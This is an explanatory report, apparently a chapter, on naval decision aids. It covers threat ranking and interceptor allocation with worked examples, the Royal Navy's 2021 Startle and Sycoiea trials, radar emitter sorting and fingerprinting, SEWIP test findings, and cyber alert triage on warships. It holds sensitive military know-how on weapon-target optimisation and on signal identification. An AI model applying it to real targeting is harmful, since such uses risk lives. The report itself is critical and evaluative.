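A larger and more independent test would still have measured agreement with experts rather than accuracy. If all 17 gave too much weight to a missing transponder reply, an algorithm with the same fault would score better than one without it. To measure accuracy, testers need to run the algorithm on tracks whose true nature they know, then count the attackers it ranks low and the harmless aircraft it ranks high. Liebhaber and Feher did find that the algorithm rated enemy tracks significantly higher on average than friendly ones, which is a sensible minimum but does not show how often it makes either error.

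The evidence supports using a threat-ranking algorithm to sort a long list of tracks into roughly the order an experienced officer would choose. Liebhaber and Feher recommended displaying the cues behind each rating, which would let the officer catch some of the algorithm's mistakes. The evidence does not justify letting the rating trigger a weapon.

### Dividing interceptors among threats

With the threats ranked, the next problem is what to fire at them. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, give the standard formula. The aim is to choose whole numbers xᵢⱼ that

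minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ · Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^(xᵢⱼ)

Here Vⱼ is the value of threat j, meaning how much it matters if that threat survives. The chance that one weapon of type i destroys threat j is pᵢⱼ, and xᵢⱼ is how many weapons of that type the ship fires at it. So 1 − pᵢⱼ is the chance that the threat survives one such shot. The product of these chances (Π) is the chance that it survives every shot. Multiplying that by Vⱼ gives the expected loss from the threat, and the formula adds up these losses over all threats (Σ). The ship cannot use more weapons than it has.

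Suppose that two missiles are approaching a ship. The first is worth 10 because it carries a large warhead, and the second is worth 6. The ship has three interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of destroying either missile. If it fires two at the first missile and one at the second, the expected loss is 10 × 0.3² + 6 × 0.3, or 2.7. The table gives the other options, and what happens to each if the true chance of success is only 0.4:

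| Interceptors at the first missile | Interceptors at the second | Expected loss if the chance is 0.7 | Expected loss if the chance is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6.27 | 8.16 |
| **2** | **1** | **2.70** | **7.20** |
| 1 | 2 | 3.54 | 8.16 |
| 0 | 3 | 10.16 | 11.30 |

Two and one is the best split in both columns. An aid that uses a kill probability of 0.7 when the true value is 0.4 therefore still recommends the best split, but its forecast is wrong. It predicts a loss of 2.7 when the expected loss is 7.2, and a 64% chance of stopping both missiles when the true chance is 26%. The tactical action officer may use that forecast to decide whether to launch decoys as well, turn the ship or ask another ship for help. Testers who check only the recommended split will miss the error, so they also have to validate the kill probabilities.

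The advice in this example holds when the chance of success is the same against both missiles and above about 0.23. Below that, firing all three interceptors at the first missile gives a lower expected loss. The advice is much less reliable when the error in the estimated chance of success differs between threats. If the true chance is 0.9 against the first missile and 0.4 against the second, the recommended split has an expected loss of 3.70, while firing one interceptor at the first and two at the second would reduce it to 3.16.

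Multiplying the survival chances also assumes that each interceptor succeeds or fails independently. Two interceptors may miss for the same reason, such as a fault in the radar that guides both. In the extreme case, where two interceptors fired at the same missile always succeed or fail together, the second adds nothing and the expected loss rises from 2.7 to 4.8.

### What the formula leaves out

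A threat rating on a seven-point scale gives only an order, but the values Vⱼ in the formula must be quantities. Using the ratings directly as values would make stopping one threat rated 6 worth exactly as much as stopping two rated 3, and nobody in Liebhaber and Feher's experiments claimed that.

The formula also has no penalty for shooting down the wrong aircraft. It treats every object in the sum as a threat, so removing any of them counts as a gain, even if it is a mislabelled airliner.

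The optimiser also places no value on an unfired missile. Each extra shot lowers the expected loss at least slightly, so the best solution uses every missile available. In the example, the third interceptor reduces the expected loss from 4.8 to 2.7, and the optimiser will fire it even if a second raid is likely within the hour. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody fires everything in practice. A usable aid needs either a limit on shots per threat or a value for unfired missiles.

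The goal of a response is open to dispute. Naeem and colleagues distinguish minimising the value of the threats that survive from maximising the value of the ships and other assets that survive. These goals can conflict when several missiles are heading for one ship, since destroying all but one of them may not save it. Planning to protect the assets handles this case better but is more sensitive to errors in the data, such as a mistake about which ship a missile is aimed at.

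*Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) considers three goals: maximizing the chance of stopping every missile in time, clearing the threats as quickly as possible, and wasting as few shots as possible. The first may be the most useful for a ship that a single hit could sink. If that is the only goal in the example, it doesn't matter which missile gets two shots and which gets one, because the chance of stopping both is 64% either way. Officers should know which goal their decision aid is designed to meet before they compare its advice with their own judgment.

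### Why large cases are hard

Three interceptors and two threats allow only eight assignments if each interceptor must go to one of the threats. With 20 interceptors and 20 threats, there are 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶. The optimiser cannot score each pairing separately and add up the scores, because the benefit of one interceptor depends on which others the ship fires at the same threat. The problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case in time that grows manageably with the number of interceptors and threats.

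One shortcut is to assign weapons one at a time, choosing the shot that lowers the expected loss the most. In the two-missile example, the first interceptor goes to the first missile (a gain of 7), the second to the second missile (4.2) and the third to the first missile again (2.1), which is the best split. Ahuja and colleagues note that the method is always optimal when all weapons are identical.

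A greedy method, which picks the best single shot first, can fail badly when weapons differ. Suppose a ship has one missile and one gun, and faces threats A and B, each of which would cause a loss of 10 if it got through. The missile has a 0.9 chance of stopping A and a 0.85 chance of stopping B. The gun has a 0.8 chance of stopping A but only a 0.1 chance of stopping B, which is barely in range. The greedy method fires the missile at A, leaving the gun for B, for an expected loss of 10. Firing the missile at B and the gun at A would reduce the expected loss to 3.5. According to Naeem and colleagues, most semi-automated systems in 2009 worked through targets one by one using a greedy method like this.

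### Faster and better solvers

Better approximate methods start from a reasonable assignment and improve it by exchanging weapons among targets. Ahuja and colleagues exchange them in a loop, in which weapon 1 takes over weapon 2's target, weapon 2 takes over weapon 3's, and so on until the last weapon takes over weapon 1's. For 80 weapons and 80 targets, their program took about 0.16 seconds and came within 0.0003% of the best possible result.

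They could measure that gap because they had also solved the problem exactly. Their exact method, branch and bound, splits the problem into cases, calculates the lowest loss each case could produce, and discards any case that cannot beat the best assignment found so far. This took about 16 hours for the 80-by-80 problem, which is too slow to use during a missile attack but valuable for checking a faster method ashore.

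Exact methods have since become fast enough for use at sea. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large‐Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch‐Price‐And‐Cut*, solved problems in seconds that had previously taken hours, and handled up to 10,000 weapons and targets on a laptop. Their method chooses a set of weapons for each target instead of deciding about one weapon at a time. Eighty weapons form more than 10²⁴ possible sets, so the method starts with a few and adds only those that could lower the total. In the tests by Pytlak and colleagues, it took about 0.02 seconds for an 80-by-80 problem and just over half a second for 400 by 400. Newer processors explain only a small part of the improvement over 2003.

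A single ship's problem is far smaller. A British Type 45 destroyer carries up to 48 air defence missiles, according to the Royal Navy's *HMS Defender destroys drone in exercise* (2023). *Heterogeneous Defensive Naval Weapon Assignment to Swarming Threats*, a naval thesis, presents a ship-defence optimiser that runs on an ordinary laptop and could update its recommendations continuously. Real schedules must also account for when each threat is within range and how many guidance radars there are. Even so, the basic calculation is now fast enough that saving time is not a good reason to accept a poor answer.

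Even an exact solution can give inaccurate advice if the data are wrong. The real figures are classified, so Ahuja and colleagues invented their data, drawing kill probabilities at random between 0.60 and 0.90. An approximate method that misses the optimum by 0.0003% does no noticeable harm, but the wrong kill probability in the two-missile example made the expected loss nearly three times what the aid predicted.

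### Firing in stages

If the ship has time, it can fire, observe the result and fire again instead of firing everything at once. Navies call this shoot-look-shoot. Suppose the ship in the example fires one interceptor at each missile and holds back the third. It then fires the third at any missile that survives, choosing the more valuable one if both do. The expected loss falls from 2.7 to about 1.8, and the ship does not need its third interceptor 49% of the time.

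Waiting to see whether the first interceptor hits before firing a second can save interceptors, but only if the crew has time for a second shot and can tell whether the first one worked. A crew with less than a minute between detection and impact may have to fire two together. If the radar wrongly reports a missile as destroyed, the crew won't fire the second interceptor it needs.

Planning in stages is much harder to do exactly. Dynamic programming, the theoretically best method, works out the right choice for every situation that could arise later, and with 30 threats there are more than a billion possible combinations of survivors. Pytlak and colleagues instead plan all the remaining stages from the current situation, carry out only the first, observe the result and plan again. Each plan assumes that no further threats will appear, so it keeps nothing in reserve for them. If new threats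 do appear, the method accounts for them at the next stage.

Chen and colleagues studied a much simpler rule, which spreads the available shots evenly over the surviving threats in each round. The rule needs no estimate of how hard each threat is to destroy, and it is exactly optimal for all three of their goals when the threats are equally hard. When the threats differ, and the number of shots per round grows at least in proportion to the number of threats, the rule takes at most a fixed number of extra rounds to clear them.

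That guarantee is less reassuring for a warship, because a ship with time for only two rounds cannot add a third. Of the three goals, the even spread does worst at stopping every threat before a deadline, which is likely to matter most to a ship under missile attack. Chen and colleagues found that rules which use each threat's difficulty come close to the optimum in simulations. They still consider an even spread sound when nobody knows the difficulties, which is a fair argument for simple rules against an unfamiliar weapon, where an optimiser using invented probabilities has no obvious advantage.

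### Learned methods

A learned method does most of the calculation ashore, where engineers train a network on many simulated engagements. At sea, the network assigns weapons to targets almost immediately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike* (2023) applied this method to an attacker's version of the problem, using trial and error in simulation to train the network. The network's results were close to an optimiser's, and it ran about 1,000 times faster. It performed well in most new scenarios, but less well when the threat level was lower or the targets' values followed a different pattern.

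This speed advantage mattered more before exact solvers became fast. For a single round of firing, an officer now gains little from getting an answer in a thousandth of a second instead of an exact one in a fiftieth, and the exact answer is proven to be the best for the given inputs. Learning is more useful for planning over several stages, though the methods are still slow to prepare. Pytlak and colleagues report that approximations of this kind have needed several hours of computation for problems with up to 60 weapons and 60 targets.

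Decoys are another reason to use learning, since the standard formula describes them poorly. *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018) explains that one decoy may divert several missiles, while a single missile may require several decoys working together. The effect depends on where the decoys are and how each missile steers, so a table with one probability for each pairing leaves out important information. The paper's method learns to schedule from the choices of human experts. Like Liebhaber and Feher's ratings, the resulting schedules may resemble an expert's choices, but this does not prove that those choices would have worked.

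*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) uses a large language model to assign interceptors. It argues that older methods usually assign interceptors before planning their flight paths, which can rule out better combinations. This is a real limitation, but optimisers can also handle both steps together. A language model would have to outperform them on the same engagements before a navy had reason to prefer it.

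### Startle and Sycoiea at sea

In May 2021, the Royal Navy tried two aids for threat evaluation and weapon assignment, Startle and Sycoiea, on the destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster. The ships were taking part in Formidable Shield, a three-week NATO exercise with live missile firings off Scotland. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) led the work.

Startle, made by the British company Roke, monitors the air picture and gives operators alerts and recommendations. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers (IMechE) reported that Dstl had awarded a £1 million contract to develop it, and that its design imitates the conditioned fear response of mammals, a rapid reaction to a signal they have learned to associate with danger. Shephard Media's *Roke, DSTL working on AI for maritime systems* described plans to connect Startle to a demonstration combat system before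 it went to sea. An earlier version, Perception, had been used commercially to protect computer networks. Roke calls Startle's architecture "explainable", but its announcement of the trial does not describe the explanations an operator would see.

Sycoiea, from the technology company CGI, handles the next step: ranking threats and recommending weapons, for a single ship or a group, much as the American prototype of 1994 was meant to do. Janes' *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of 'ASD/FS-21'* gives its full name as System Coordinating Integrated Effect Assignment. Both aids ran alongside the ships' existing combat management systems, and the crew made the decisions.

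The Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) claimed that Sycoiea let crews identify incoming missiles and advise on the best weapon faster than even the most experienced operator. A leading seaman on Lancaster said he had identified missile threats more quickly than usual. The government's press release, *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time*, added that the software improved early detection and helped commanders select the best weapon or other countermeasure.

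The "first time" in that title needs qualifying, because Roke's announcement mentions an earlier, successful sea trial in which Startle detected air and surface threats for the Royal Navy. Lancaster's weapon engineer officer said more narrowly that the Navy had experimented with AI before but had never tested it against live missiles, which fits both accounts.

None of these accounts gives a performance figure, and no fuller results appear to have followed. They do not report the number of test runs, the seconds saved, the missed threats or the false alarms. They also do not compare crews working with and without the aids, or report how often Sycoiea recommended the weapon that experts would later have judged best. Speed alone proves little, since software that raised an alert for every track would also be faster than the most experienced operator. A missile firing is also a poor test of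 how often an aid would raise a false alarm on an ordinary day near an airway, because the crew expects an attack.

Janes described the trial as an operational experiment, and it was worthwhile as one because it showed that the software could run on real ships with real sensors and that at least some sailors liked using it. Dstl's programme manager said his team could prove in the laboratory that the AI worked, but that getting sailors to use it themselves was "brilliant".

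Roke had said that lessons from the trial would support the development of a product the Navy could deploy. At the next Formidable Shield, in 2023, HMS Defender shot down a target drone, and a petty officer described using "experimental hardware and software" to push the ship's sensors to the limit, but the Royal Navy account does not mention Startle or Sycoiea. In January 2025 the Ministry of Defence awarded BAE Systems £285 million to maintain and modernise the combat management systems on its frigates, destroyers and aircraft carriers. The ministry's announcement, carried in ASDNews' *Threat Detection Systems on Royal Navy Warships Upgraded* (2025), lists threat evaluation and weapon assignment among the tools these systems provide, but it does not mention Startle or Sycoiea either. It is therefore unclear whether Roke's planned product was developed or whether any of the software from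 2021 is now in service.

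## Identifying radar emissions and advising on electronic defence

Liebhaber and Feher's study of experienced crews found that the type of radar an aircraft is using was one of the six cues that mattered most. A ship's electronic support measures receive radar signals without transmitting, and a computer and an operator identify the type of radar that sent each one. They can sometimes do this before the ship's own radar detects the contact. This identification also guides electronic defence, because a decoy that draws off one kind of missile may have no effect on another.

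### From pulses to a radar type

Most radars transmit in short pulses. According to Agnihotri and Kaur (2026), in *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings*, a receiver normally records each pulse's time of arrival, frequency, length, direction and strength. It does not record distance, so it can determine a radar's direction but not its position.

Pulses from every radar in the area arrive in one stream, and software has to sort them by source before it can identify anything. Direction helps, but *WVEmbs with its Masking* (2025) notes that directions overlap when the sources are close together. Timing then matters more. Suppose one radar sends a pulse every 1,000 microseconds and another every 700, and the receiver records pulses at these times:

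0, 100, 800, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000, 2,200, 2,900, 3,000, 3,600, 4,000

The gaps between neighbouring pulses look irregular, but when the software compares every pulse with every later one, it finds a gap of 700 microseconds five times and a gap of 1,000 microseconds four times. Multiples of these gaps, such as 1,400, also recur, but no gap between pulses from different radars occurs more than twice. The software can then separate the pulses that repeat every 700 microseconds from those that repeat every 1,000.

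This works well for steady radars but badly when a radar varies its timing, the receiver misses pulses, or many radars transmit at once. *BladeSEI* (White, Jones and colleagues, 2026) adds that software-controlled radars can change their settings from one pulse to the next, and that one such radar could imitate several.

Once the software has separated a radar's pulses, it compares their measurements with a library of known emitters. The values in this table are invented:

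| | Frequency (MHz) | Interval between pulses (microseconds) | Pulse length (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measured signal** | 9,410 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Radar A, on a hostile patrol aircraft | 9,350–9,450 | 900–1,050 | 0.4–0.7 |
| Radar B, on fishing vessels | 9,380–9,440 | 950–1,200 | 0.3–0.6 |

The signal fits both entries, and measuring it more precisely would not tell them apart because their ranges overlap. An operator needs other evidence, such as how the radar's beam sweeps, or whether the track on that bearing is moving at 10 knots or 250. How common each radar is in the area also matters, just as base rates matter when a contact fails to answer an IFF query.

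If radar B is missing from the library, the signal fits only radar A, and the display shows a single, unambiguous match to a hostile aircraft. An outdated entry has the same effect. If the library lists radar B's interval as 1,100 to 1,200 microseconds, but the fishing fleet has since bought a newer model with an interval outside that range, radar A is again the only match. A gap in the library can therefore make an answer look more certain, because fewer entries fit the signal.

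All US Navy surface combatants carry some version of the AN/SLQ-32, the standard American equipment for this work. Miller (1993), in *User Interface Design and Evaluation of a Shipboard Electronic Warfare Console*, put its library at about 130 emitters and wrote that its automatic classification "frequently is wrong" and always needed an operator's evaluation. Operators often had to check the answer in printed books. The Navy has since replaced much of that equipment, but overlapping and missing entries are problems for any library.

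### Learned sorting

A learned sorter does not depend on finding a steady rhythm in the pulses. Agnihotri and Kaur trained a network to give similar numerical descriptions to pulses from the same radar. A second algorithm then groups pulses whose descriptions are close together. It does not need the number of radars as an input, which is useful at sea, where that number is unknown.

All the signals were simulated, because real recordings of intercepted radars are generally classified. The main test used the Turing Synthetic Radar Dataset, a public collection from the Alan Turing Institute. Its test files contain up to 110 transmitters, but on average only about nine were active in each group of 256 pulses that the network sorted. The best version reached an F1 score of 0.58, where 1 is perfect.

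That score may overstate the network's performance. The training and test pulses came from earlier and later parts of the same ten simulated files, so the training data probably included many of the radars in the test. On separate simulated streams, the same version scored about 0.80 when 10% of the pulses were missing and 0.75 when 30% were missing. It scored 0.73 when missing pulses were combined with other interference.

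In one comparison, the network scored 0.87 when it had each pulse's arrival time and 0.37 when it had only the pulses' order. This fits the hand-worked example above, where nearly all the information is in the gaps between pulses and none is in their order.

Speed may also be a problem. The program sorted about 15,000 pulses a second, and a typical radar may send 1,000 a second, so about 15 radars in continuous view would fill its capacity. If the groups of pulses overlap by half, as they did in the tests, the program handles each pulse twice and the limit falls to seven or eight radars. Most of the processing time was spent grouping the pulses rather than running the network, so a faster grouping method would help most.

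When radar pulses overlap, a receiver cannot measure them cleanly. *Blind Source Separation of Radar Signals in Time Domain Using Deep Learning* (2025) proposes separating the raw signals before measuring any pulses, using neural networks adapted from ones that separate sounds in audio recordings.

### Telling one transmitter from another of the same type

A library match identifies the type of radar. Dozens of ships may carry the same type, some of them friendly, so navies also want to recognise the individual set. Small manufacturing differences leave traces in the signal, and a neural network can learn to recognise them. Engineers call this specific emitter identification, or radio fingerprinting.

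White and colleagues tested it on real transmissions. They bought 12 software-controlled radios of the same model in a single batch and had each one transmit radar-like pulses across a chamber that absorbs echoes. Then they added artificial noise to the recordings to find out how far the accuracy would fall:

| Signal strength relative to noise | Best network's F1, plain pulse | Best network's F1, pulse that sweeps in frequency |
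|---|---|---|
| About 300 times (25 dB) | Above 0.98 | Above 0.98 |
| 10 times (10 dB) | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Equal (0 dB) | Near guessing | Near guessing |

With 12 radios, a random guess is right about 8% of the time. The choice of network also mattered. A second network scored only 0.31 on the plain pulse at 10 dB, compared with more than 0.95 at 25 dB.

Buying the radios in one batch made the task harder, because radios from the same batch differ very little. But White and colleagues made it easier by setting the radios' filters to exaggerate the differences between units, drawing the training and test pulses at random from the same recording session and receiver channel, and using the test pulses to decide which version of each network to keep. A network can do well under these conditions by learning something about that day or that receiver instead of the radio, much as the ship-sound classifiers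 did well by memorising ships.

So far, the 0.98 shows that the 12 radios can be told apart within a session, but not that a ship could recognise one of them a week later. The researchers know this and built the collection so that others could check. It includes a repeat of the whole session on the next day, another session after they had heated the radios on a 70°C hot plate, and recordings from three more receiver channels. The paper reports no results for any of these.

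### Recognising a radar that is not in the training data

Radar classifiers have the same difficulty with unfamiliar emitters as sonar classifiers have with unfamiliar ships, and a high confidence score can hide it. Suppose a network is trained only on radars A, B and C. Its three probabilities must add up to 100%, so it may label an unfamiliar radar 95% A because the radar resembles A slightly more than the others. This is the same mistake that a missing library entry causes, and the high score doesn't rule it out because it only compares A with B and C.

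*Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors* (2025) treats detecting unknown emitters as separate from identifying known ones, and harder to train for, because there are few or no labelled examples of unknown signals. These signals may come from new equipment or from a transmitter imitating another.

*Online Specific Emitter Identification via Collision-Alleviated Signal Hash* (2025) describes several approaches. The simplest is to reject a signal when the highest probability is low, which does not help with the 95% in the example. Others train the network to group each known emitter's signals into a tight cluster and reject any signal far from every cluster, or generate artificial outliers and train the network to put them in an extra class. Researchers developed the first two for Wi-Fi and ZigBee devices, so it is unclear how well they would work on military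 radars.

How often a classifier labels a radar "unknown" depends on its settings. Suppose a ship detects 200 radars in a day, and 10 of them are new to the classifier. A setting that labels 80% of new radars and 5% of familiar ones "unknown" will produce about 18 unknowns and misidentify two of the new radars. A stricter setting that labels 95% of new radars and 20% of familiar ones "unknown" would nearly always catch the new ones, but it would produce about 48 unknowns, 38 of them radars it should have recognised. Somebody has to look into each unknown, so the right setting depends partly on how many an operator can handle.

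### The operator's console

Miller studied that question for the AN/SLQ-32. An operator hears an alert, selects the new emitter on the screen and examines its measurements, including the sound of its sweep. The operator then searches the library or the printed books, accepts the computer's identification or enters a different one, and logs the result. The existing screen was monochrome and arranged emitters in three rings, one each for friendly emitters, missiles and everything else. An emitter's position on its ring showed its direction but not its distance.

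In the first experiment, 12 participants identified emitters on eight versions of the display, at three levels of crowding. Each version was in colour or monochrome, used abstract symbols or recognisable icons, and showed bearing alone or bearing with range. Miller's performance score combined time, errors and how hard participants found the work. Adding range improved the score by 60%, colour by 17% and icons by 15%.

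The second experiment tested two more thorough redesigns. Both used range, colour and icons, and replaced the printed books with a searchable on-screen library. They also drew each emitter's measurements as a polygon, so a mismatch with a library entry appeared as a difference in shape. One design used command keys, and the other let people select items by pointing.

With either design, participants processed twice as many emitters as on the existing console. One type of error fell by 50% with the command keys and by 67% with pointing, and another type disappeared. Reported workload fell by more than half, and performance held up as the display became more crowded. Participants were equally fast with both designs but made significantly fewer errors with pointing.

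These effects are large, and the task was modelled on what operators did. But the redesigns changed many things at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the searchable library, which may well have been the most useful part. Miller also generated the signal values at random and used fewer measurements than real operators do. The experiments would not have exposed a fault in the library itself, since they measured how well people matched signals to the entries they had.

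Electronic support measures do not provide range, so the console takes it from a radar track on the same bearing. The range is therefore useful only if the software picks the right track. If two contacts lie on that bearing and it picks the wrong one, the display will show the emitter at a precise but false position. The old screen had its faults, but it did not suggest that the operator knew the distance.

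### Recommending decoys and jamming

A ship can defend itself against a missile without hitting it. A decoy gives the missile something else to home on, and jamming interferes with the radar that guides it. An aid that recommends these measures starts with the missile's type, then takes into account which measures should work against that type, how much time is left and how many decoys remain. Conditions around the ship also matter because a floating or airborne decoy drifts with the wind while the ship moves on. The operator's duties, as Miller lists them, include choosing the type and number of decoys, selecting a launcher and checking that the launch took place, which are hard to do by hand in under a minute.

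The US Navy has added software called the Soft Kill Coordination Subsystem to some of its equipment. "Soft kill" means defeating a missile without destroying it. According to the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests, the software draws on information from the combat management system to make better use of decoys and other countermeasures.

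Advice on electronic defence has to take account of the ship's own missiles. In a hypothetical case, an interceptor has a 70% chance of stopping an incoming missile and a decoy has a 60% chance of diverting it. If neither affects the other, using both gives an 88% chance of protecting the ship (1 − 0.3 × 0.4). But a decoy may confuse the radar that guides the interceptor, or make the target turn at the wrong moment. If this cuts the interceptor's chance to 20%, using both gives 68% (1 − 0.8 × 0.4), slightly less than the interceptor alone. Separate aids for missiles and decoys would then each give advice that is sensible by itself but leaves the ship less safe when combined.

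There are other reasons to plan interceptors and electronic defences together. The crew may waste an interceptor on a missile that a decoy has already drawn away, or a diverted missile may home in on a neighbouring ship. Jamming can also disrupt friendly radars and radios that use nearby frequencies. The ship's receivers pick up friendly transmissions too, so the software needs data on which radars its own group is using, or it may report one of them as a threat.

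Coordination is becoming harder as the equipment spreads out. JED (2023), an electronic warfare journal, describes a jamming pod for helicopters, then in flight tests, and early work on a decoy that would operate away from the ship for long periods. A decision aid that directs all this equipment must track where each device is and what it is transmitting.

### Public test findings on the AN/SLQ-32 upgrades

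The US Navy is modernising the AN/SLQ-32 in stages under the Surface Electronic Warfare Improvement Program (SEWIP). Block 1 replaced obsolete parts and gave the operator a new console. Block 2 brought new antennas and receivers, and Block 3 adds more powerful jamming.

The console work seems to have helped. DOT&E's *Surface Electronic Warfare Improvement Program (SEWIP)* reported that a later version of Block 1 improved operators' situational awareness and the fit between people and equipment, but it gives no figures comparable to Miller's.

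*Surface Electronic Warfare Improvement Program (SEWIP) Block 2*, in DOT&E's report for fiscal 2015, concluded that the upgraded equipment would have no "operational utility" until the Navy corrected the deficiencies. The crew had also received unrealistic help during the test, which influenced some of the results. The Navy ran a second phase of testing and approved full-rate production in September 2016.

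The DoD Inspector General's *Surface Electronic Warfare Improvement Program* (2017), originally marked secret, examined how the programme was managed. According to Mönch's *Declassified assessment highlights failings in major US Navy electronic warfare programme*, the inspector general found that the programme office had put two versions of Block 1 into full production without resolving all their major deficiencies. The second phase of testing for Block 2 cost $1.8 million, and the schedule slipped by almost two years.

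In April 2021 the Navy tested Block 2 for two days on the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford, against stand-ins for anti-ship missiles and targeting radars. DOT&E's preliminary assessment identified several shortcomings that could reduce operators' awareness or "cause unnecessary missile firings". It also suggested that the equipment broke down more often than the requirement allows. The manufacturer told Breaking Defense (2022) that it already knew of several of the findings and had addressed them with the Navy, though only another test could confirm this.

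Because ships and other test resources were not available, the Navy ran no operational tests of Block 2's effectiveness in fiscal 2023 or 2024, only cyber security tests. It planned a test on the destroyer USS Mason in fiscal 2025, but bad weather and problems with the ship prevented it. In its annual report of March 2026, DOT&E therefore concluded that there were not enough data to determine whether Block 2 is effective. DOT&E expected the Navy to finish the tests in fiscal 2026, which ended in September.

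The results will go into a classified report. The public record shows when tests took place and briefly what kind of fault occurred, but not how often the equipment misidentifies a radar, how many false missile warnings it gives or which threats it handles badly. Officers with the right clearance can read more, but the testing is also limited. DOT&E reports that the Navy cannot imitate several of the most demanding threats in a test, and has asked the Navy to fix this every year since fiscal 2021. DOT&E also wants trials in crowded, complex signal environments, where the simulated sorters did worst.

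Block 3 has even less evidence behind it. The Navy planned to begin its first operational test in September 2025 on the destroyer USS Pinckney, but the ship was not available. The Navy has nevertheless kept buying the system, ordering up to nine more in March 2026, including the first for an aircraft carrier. According to ASDNews (2026), that order brings the total on contract to as many as 24.

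## Detecting and answering cyber attacks on ships and naval networks

Tracking, threat ranking and electronic defence all run on networked computers. An attacker who gets into those computers could alter tracks, blank a display or stop the engines without appearing on a sensor. Detecting intruders with software poses much the same problem as detecting missiles with it, because hostile events are rare, harmless ones are very common, and a wrong response can do serious damage.

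### What there is to defend

A warship has broadly three kinds of network, and disconnecting one of them by mistake has very different effects:

| Network | What it does | Effect of disconnecting it by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Office | Email, personnel records, supplies, maintenance paperwork | Delay and inconvenience |
| Combat system | Joins sensors, displays and weapons | The crew may lose the air picture or the ability to fire |
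| Control systems | Run the engines, electrical power, steering and pumps | The ship may lose propulsion, power or steering |

Engineers call the last group industrial control systems, because similar equipment runs factories and power stations. This equipment often stays in service for decades, and some of it is too old or too limited to run protective software.

These networks are not fully separate. Technicians carry laptops and software updates from one to another, and equipment sends maintenance data ashore. The networks also depend on each other physically. Radars need electricity and cooling water, so an attack on the control systems can disable the weapons without entering the combat system.

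### Signatures and anomalies

Signature detection compares files and network traffic with a list of known attacks. The simplest signature is a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single character in the file changes the code, so a hash matches only identical copies. Broader signatures describe patterns that several versions of an attack share. Like a library of radar emitters, a signature list works well only for what it contains, and a ship with a slow satellite link may receive updates late.

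Anomaly detection starts from a record of normal activity. Suppose a pump controller receives about 200 commands an hour, with a typical variation of about 10. If it receives 260 in an hour, the difference is six times the typical variation, so the software raises an alert even if nobody has seen that kind of attack before.

Unusual activity is often harmless, though, and in this case the crew may be testing the pump. A detector trained during a quiet transit may raise alerts throughout a battle-stations drill, when the crew has the least time to look at them. It may also miss an intruder who was active during training or manipulated the training data, because it has learned to treat that activity as normal. This method tends to work better on control systems than on office networks, because control systems mostly repeat the same few messages.

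Many commercial products instead use a learned classifier, trained on harmful and harmless files.

### A million events a day

Suppose a ship's networks produce a million events a day, such as logins, connections and opened files, and ten of them are malicious. A detector flags 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It raises about 1,000 false alerts and 10 real ones a day, so about 1% of its alerts are real.

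Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely change that figure. Reducing the false-alarm rate makes a much larger difference:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

*AI ATAC 1*, a study for the US Navy (Bridges, Weber and colleagues, 2023), allows half an hour of work for each alert. At that rate, 1,010 alerts a day would take 505 hours of work, which would require 21 people on duty at all times, more than any ship can spare.

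Alert ranking puts the alerts most worth checking at the top. The software can group alerts that involve the same computer or account, and it can give more weight to alerts about a steering controller than to alerts about a printer. Suppose a crew keeps one person on duty at all times and can check 48 alerts a day. If the ranking puts eight of the day's ten real alerts among those 48, one in six of the alerts checked is real. The crew doesn't read the other two real alerts, so testers need to measure what the crew misses as well as what the detector misses.

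The crew can miss some malicious events and still detect an intrusion, because an intrusion usually takes several steps. If ten events belong to one intrusion and the detector has an independent 50% chance of flagging each, it will miss all ten in about one in 1,000 intrusions. A navy can therefore accept a lower detection rate per event in exchange for far fewer false alarms. However, the chances of detecting each step are seldom fully independent, and a tool that cannot recognise one step of an unfamiliar attack may well miss the next.

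### When the response does the damage

Besides raising an alert, software may respond to an attack automatically by blocking an account, disconnecting a computer or replacing its contents with a clean copy. According to *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026), organisations already use playbooks that do this when a signature matches, without waiting for a person. There is good reason to act quickly, since an intruder can move between computers in minutes.

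With the detector in the example, automatic disconnection would cut off about 100 healthy machines or accounts for every one under attack. In an office, this would inconvenience many people, but on a ship in a narrow channel, disconnecting the steering controller could put the ship aground. An attacker could also stop the ship by triggering a false alarm about the controller, without taking it over.

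Whether to act automatically depends on what the response costs as well as on how likely the attack is. If disconnecting a machine stops the attack, it is worthwhile when

chance that the alert is real × harm avoided > cost of disconnecting

Suppose a successful attack would cause 100 units of harm. If disconnecting an office laptop causes 1 unit of harm, disconnecting it makes sense when the alert has more than a 1% chance of being real. If disconnecting an engine controller causes 50 units, the chance must exceed 50%. A single threshold for the whole ship would therefore be wrong for at least one of these devices.

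The effects of disconnecting a system are also hard to predict. In January 2025 the US Navy simulated weapon damage on the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford. DOT&E's *CVN 78 Gerald R. Ford-Class Nuclear Aircraft Carrier* reports that the trial revealed previously undetected dependencies among vital systems, which affected the ship's ability to carry out its mission. An automatic response that relies on an incomplete map of such dependencies could shut down more than its designers intended. Safer responses include recording more data, refusing new connections while existing ones continue, or switching to local manual control. Navies also have to decide who may authorize more drastic responses.

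### AI ATAC and the Navy's malware tests

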